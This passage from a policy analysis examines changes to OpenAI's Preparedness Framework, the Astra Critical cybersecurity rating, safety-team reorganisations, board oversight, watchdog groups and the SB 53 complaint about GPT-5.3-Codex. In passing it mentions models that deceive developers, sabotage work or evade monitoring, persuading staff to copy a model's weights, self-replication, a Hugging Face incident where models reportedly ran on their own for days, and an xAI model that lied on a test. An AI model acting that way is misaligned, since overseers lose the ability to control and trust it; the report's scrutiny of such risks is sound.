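| Test cadence | Before, during and after training, and after every more-than-twofold rise in effective compute | Before each covered deployment, and on a chosen checkpoint if OpenAI forecasts severe risk during development | No |
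| Publication | No promise | Results for "major deployments", with redactions where necessary | No |

OpenAI therefore did not log that it had dropped the audit promise, the monthly reports and the fixed test cadence, or that it had narrowed the rule on fine-tuning. Anyone relying on the log would have missed most of the cuts to the procedural promises, which were the easiest parts of version 1 to check. But OpenAI also left out the new promise to publish results, which strengthened the framework. The omissions may have been careless rather than meant to hide cuts, though the effect on readers was much the same.

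The press made the change in the release rule look larger than it was. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a medium risk, but that limit applied only to the risk after mitigation. Both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model behind adequate safeguards, but they differ in how it must show that the safeguards are adequate. Version 1 required staff to repeat the dangerous-capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method OpenAI calls "flawed" in the log. AI Lab Watch agreed, because a model that refuses direct questions will do badly on such tests even if a jailbreak could still elicit dangerous answers. Version 2 instead calls for tests of each safeguard, which is a better method, but OpenAI also replaced a defined limit with the undefined standard of "sufficiently".

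OpenAI also changed some thresholds, not always in its own favour. Under version 1, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to develop exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model could reach sooner. The threshold for AI research rose. Version 1 counted fully autonomous research as Critical, giving the example of finding a way to halve the computing power needed for training. Version 2 requires a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. A model's ability to survive and copy itself in the wild was Critical in version 1 but has no threshold in version 2, because OpenAI made it a Research Category.

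Goldman and Kahn reported that several experts on social media welcomed the clearer categories and the attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Bogen found it useful that companies shared their thinking, but said it would be "a troubling trend" if they gave certain risks less priority just as their systems approached those risks.

### The removal of persuasion

In version 2, OpenAI limits the Tracked Categories to dangers that meet five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion does not meet these criteria but did not say which ones it fails. It argued that many of the problems persuasion poses need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and its investigations of influence operations. An AI safety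 researcher outside the company, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found this reasonable. He said that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Research at Cornell and MIT illustrates the ambiguity, since chatbots there were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories.

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. OpenAI's criteria don't clearly exclude the worst cases, because a government cannot easily rerun an election that a persuasive model has swung.

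In version 1, the category covered deception and social engineering as well as politics, and the sample scorecard included a test of whether a model could persuade employees to copy its weights to a new location. Version 2 mentions them under two Research Categories, which have no thresholds that would block a release. This is a stronger objection than the one about propaganda, because a model that can persuade staff to bypass security undermines safeguards in every other category.

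OpenAI wrote that it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities, but it no longer promised to do so before each release or to hold a model back because of the results. Fortune's report that OpenAI would stop assessing persuasion before release goes somewhat further than what OpenAI wrote.

### The clause on rivals

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in a Tracked Category if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may then make the change only on three conditions:

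- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that one company's safeguards achieve little once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Zach Stein-Perlman approved of the clause in AI Lab Watch. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but he thought a promise to say so publicly and share evidence was better than none. He added that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

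Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The third condition is meant to prevent such a race, but it would do little if the rival had almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then cut its own substantially and still be more protective. The first condition would have to be the main limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

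Goldman and Kahn also reported, misleadingly, that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause concerns how strong the safeguards must be. Nothing in version 2 makes the release of a Critical model depend on whether a rival has already released one, and version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

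Critics paid less attention to a provision a few paragraphs earlier. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it must consider, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI can therefore take a rival's conduct into account without lowering its formal requirements or having to meet the three conditions, which include public acknowledgement.

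### The framework in 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach. The new document covers harmful manipulation and the full range of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI had removed subjects from its Tracked Categories a year earlier that it now had to address in a document written for regulators.

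Version 2's hardest test began on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By 1 September it had firmer evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This finding closely follows the wording of version 2. Version 1's phrase "all software projects" would have given OpenAI more room to rate the same abilities as High.

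OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The release itself did not breach version 2, which allows OpenAI to deploy a Critical model with sufficient safeguards. Whether OpenAI complied during development is more debatable. Under version 2, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. But some training of Astra continued because it met the new security requirements. OpenAI can argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating and that those requirements were the safeguards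 the rule called for. A stricter reader would answer that OpenAI was setting the standard while development continued.

OpenAI also wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. This was a forecast, not a promise, and it seems to have been wrong. In the post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote only that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already under way and said most of the existing document dated from 2023. Parts of the cybersecurity threshold date from that year, but the release rule, the categories and most of the procedures date from April 2025.

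When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, its link to the Preparedness Framework still led to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company uses sandboxes, monitoring and blocking safeguards from training to deployment. OpenAI appears not to have published a version 3 by early December 2026, so the rules for its most dangerous models are split between the 2025 framework and a series of blog posts.

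## Who was responsible, and who could check: team leaders, the board committee and watchdogs

OpenAI has reorganised its preparedness work four times since July 2024, and for most of 2025 nobody publicly held the title of head of preparedness. Changes of leader affect who inside the company could have insisted on a test and who can now tell outsiders whether it took place, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI skipped one.

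### The heads of preparedness

Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, was the first head of the Preparedness team. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning without announcing it. The company said he would still do core safety work, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Less than a week later, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking what the company was doing to meet its public safety commitments. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

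Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over. Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, ran the team from day to day, according to a report in The Information that Obsolete cites. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024. Around late March 2025, Candela gave up the post to become what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing version 2 of the framework and was excited about his new work. Obsolete described his move as part of a wider loss of safety leaders, including the heads of two teams that OpenAI disbanded in 2024.

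OpenAI did not advertise for a new head of preparedness until late December 2025. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that the job paid $555,000 plus equity and that Altman warned applicants it would be stressful. Altman said OpenAI needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse its models' growing abilities. In July 2025, while the post was vacant, the company launched ChatGPT agent, its first product with safeguards for High biological capability. So OpenAI could apply the framework without a head of preparedness, but outsiders had no obvious person to hold responsible for the result.

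In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate", and Scandinaro wrote that there was "not much time" for the work ahead.

Six months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the break-in at Hugging Face. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the reorganisation would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". But on 18 August a spokesperson denied that the team was gone. The leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to an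 update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

The two accounts largely agree about who now does the work, but disagree about whether specialists in separate groups under one head of safety are still a team. Constantin's main criticism was that no single team had a complete view any longer. OpenAI could reply that Jain did. Scandinaro moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. It is unclear whether anyone will succeed him as head of preparedness, a post that OpenAI's governance documents still mentioned in May.

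Version 1 assigned the tests and monthly reports to the Preparedness team, so disbanding the team under that version would have left nobody responsible for several promises. Version 2 puts the SAG in charge of overseeing the framework, so the reorganisation probably broke no rule even if the Financial Times was right. The assessments also continued, and on 18 August OpenAI was still weighing evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

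### The Safety Advisory Group

By the time Candela's move became public, OpenAI had put "all governance" of its safety work under the SAG, a spokesperson told Obsolete. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had led the group for about two months. Its leaders serve rotating one-year terms, which OpenAI said balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. The spokesperson said Agarwal's responsibilities included "all of the evaluation calls" about which mitigations a model needed.

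The SAG dates from version 1 of the framework, although Obsolete wrote that version 2 introduced it. In 2024, the Preparedness team warned the group about the tight GPT-4o schedule. In version 2, OpenAI did not name the group's members and described them only as a "cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", so outsiders cannot judge how many also have a stake in launching products.

As under version 1, the SAG has no veto, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice or decide without it. Version 2 lets ordinary employees request a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations, which OpenAI promises to investigate. These rights partly address a former employee's complaint to Obsolete about siloed safety procedures, but they help the public only if an employee speaks out.

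### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024 to advise its board on critical safety decisions. Its members were Altman, other directors and five employees, including Madry and Weng. As chief executive, Altman therefore sat on a committee that was supposed to oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI limited membership to directors and removed Altman, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. A spokesperson declined to discuss Altman's departure from the committee with Obsolete. OpenAI said that the new committee could delay a release until it was satisfied that safety concerns had been addressed. The board can also reverse the leadership's decisions.

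The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a for-profit company. KQED linked the change to an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's attorney general set similar conditions. The SSC remained part of the non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Under the conditions, it can require more safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter may attend the for-profit company's board meetings but may not be a board member.

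On paper, the committee is a much stronger check than the SAG. But when the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. So outsiders can't tell whether the committee has stopped a model, found no reason to, or never seriously considered it. OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee has delayed without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

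The committee has since taken on two more public tasks. OpenAI told Nolan that the committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face incident, and that the company would publish a technical report afterwards. The committee also receives material changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators. OpenAI must publish those changes, with its reasons, within 30 days, which is a firmer rule than any it has set for changes to the Preparedness Framework.

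### The Midas Project and the OpenAI Files

The Midas Project, founded by Tyler Johnston, compares what AI companies promise with what they publish. Its public dashboard, Watchtower, lists changes to safety policies and apparent violations. The group also monitors OpenAI's competitors, as Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, for example, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the rule did not apply to a coding model. The group can find such contradictions in public documents, but it cannot see whether a company ran a test and kept the results private.

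In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of large technology companies, published the OpenAI Files, an online collection of material on the company's restructuring, Altman's integrity, conflicts of interest, transparency and safety. They compiled it mainly from court documents, company records, news reports and statements by former employees. The groups accused OpenAI of rushing safety evaluations and having a "culture of recklessness". The collection makes scattered material easier to find, but it often repeats earlier reporting, including on GPT-4o, so it does not independently confirm that reporting.

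The compilers said they had received no funding or editorial help from Elon Musk or any OpenAI competitor. OpenAI was then in a legal fight with Musk, one of its founders. Later in 2025, its lawyers subpoenaed the Midas Project and several other critics of the company's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding such groups. Johnston objected that the subpoena also sought details of his contacts with journalists and congressional offices. A critic's funding might explain which facts they collect, but it doesn't affect whether the documents are genuine.

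### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken a California law, SB 53, by failing to follow its Preparedness Framework. The law, which took effect that January, requires major AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The complaint could have become the law's first test, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

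GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out.

Version 2 requires several protections for a model at that level, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These guard against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, not a person who misuses it. The requirement covers use by OpenAI's own staff, so any breach was in the company's internal use of the model, although press coverage focused on the public release.

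OpenAI said in the system card that it had "recently realized" the requirement's wording was ambiguous, but it did not claim to have met the requirement. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

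Version 2 offers some support for this reading. It uses the phrase "in conjunction with" beside the list of safeguards, where it describes how a model might get around OpenAI's monitoring and compromise its other protections. A separate entry on long-range autonomy proposes a misalignment report for any autonomous model with High capability. That entry would be partly redundant if High cybersecurity capability were enough on its own.

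The critics' reading is closer to the wording of the requirement, which does not mention autonomy. The item before it, on misuse, applies only "for external deployment", so OpenAI wrote limits into the list where it wanted them. Version 2 also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. If a lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement, OpenAI should have documented it in a safeguards report instead of treating it as a reason not to write one.

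Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and reported that Steven Adler had investigated and found OpenAI's explanation unconvincing.

Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI might have breached the rule even under the company's own interpretation. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its experts, including the SAG. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it did not take the same precaution for autonomy. The system card reports that a US government institute found the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This falls short of running a whole attack without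 direction, but it should have made OpenAI more cautious about concluding that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

OpenAI also conceded that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. So if the requirement applied, OpenAI had probably not met it. The critics have the better case on the wording, though OpenAI's account of what it intended is plausible. But OpenAI could have amended the framework before using the model widely, and it explained its interpretation only in the system card published at launch.

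### What the authorities did

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation into the complaint, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it by early December 2026. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz doubted that a fine of that size would delay a release by even a day. He also pointed out that the law awkwardly exposes OpenAI to punishment for making a good promise and being honest about not meeting it, while a company that promised less would be at less risk.

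Later that year, in May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law. It has no equivalent of the disputed requirement, and it describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. Breaking a rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore no longer violate SB 53, unless OpenAI also makes misleading statements about what it did. Gallagher had criticised Anthropic for a similar arrangement, with detailed promises in a voluntary policy and vaguer ones in the document with legal force.

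The Hugging Face incident revived the complaint. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which undermined any similar defence for them. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked in July. The incident does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, because the models involved were the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model.

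In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The next month, the Midas Project made a second accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments the company had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

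By then Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued the company, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Bonta's office presented the case as one about cybersecurity incidents, not the February complaint, but it could let a court demand internal safety records that the Midas Project has never been able to see.
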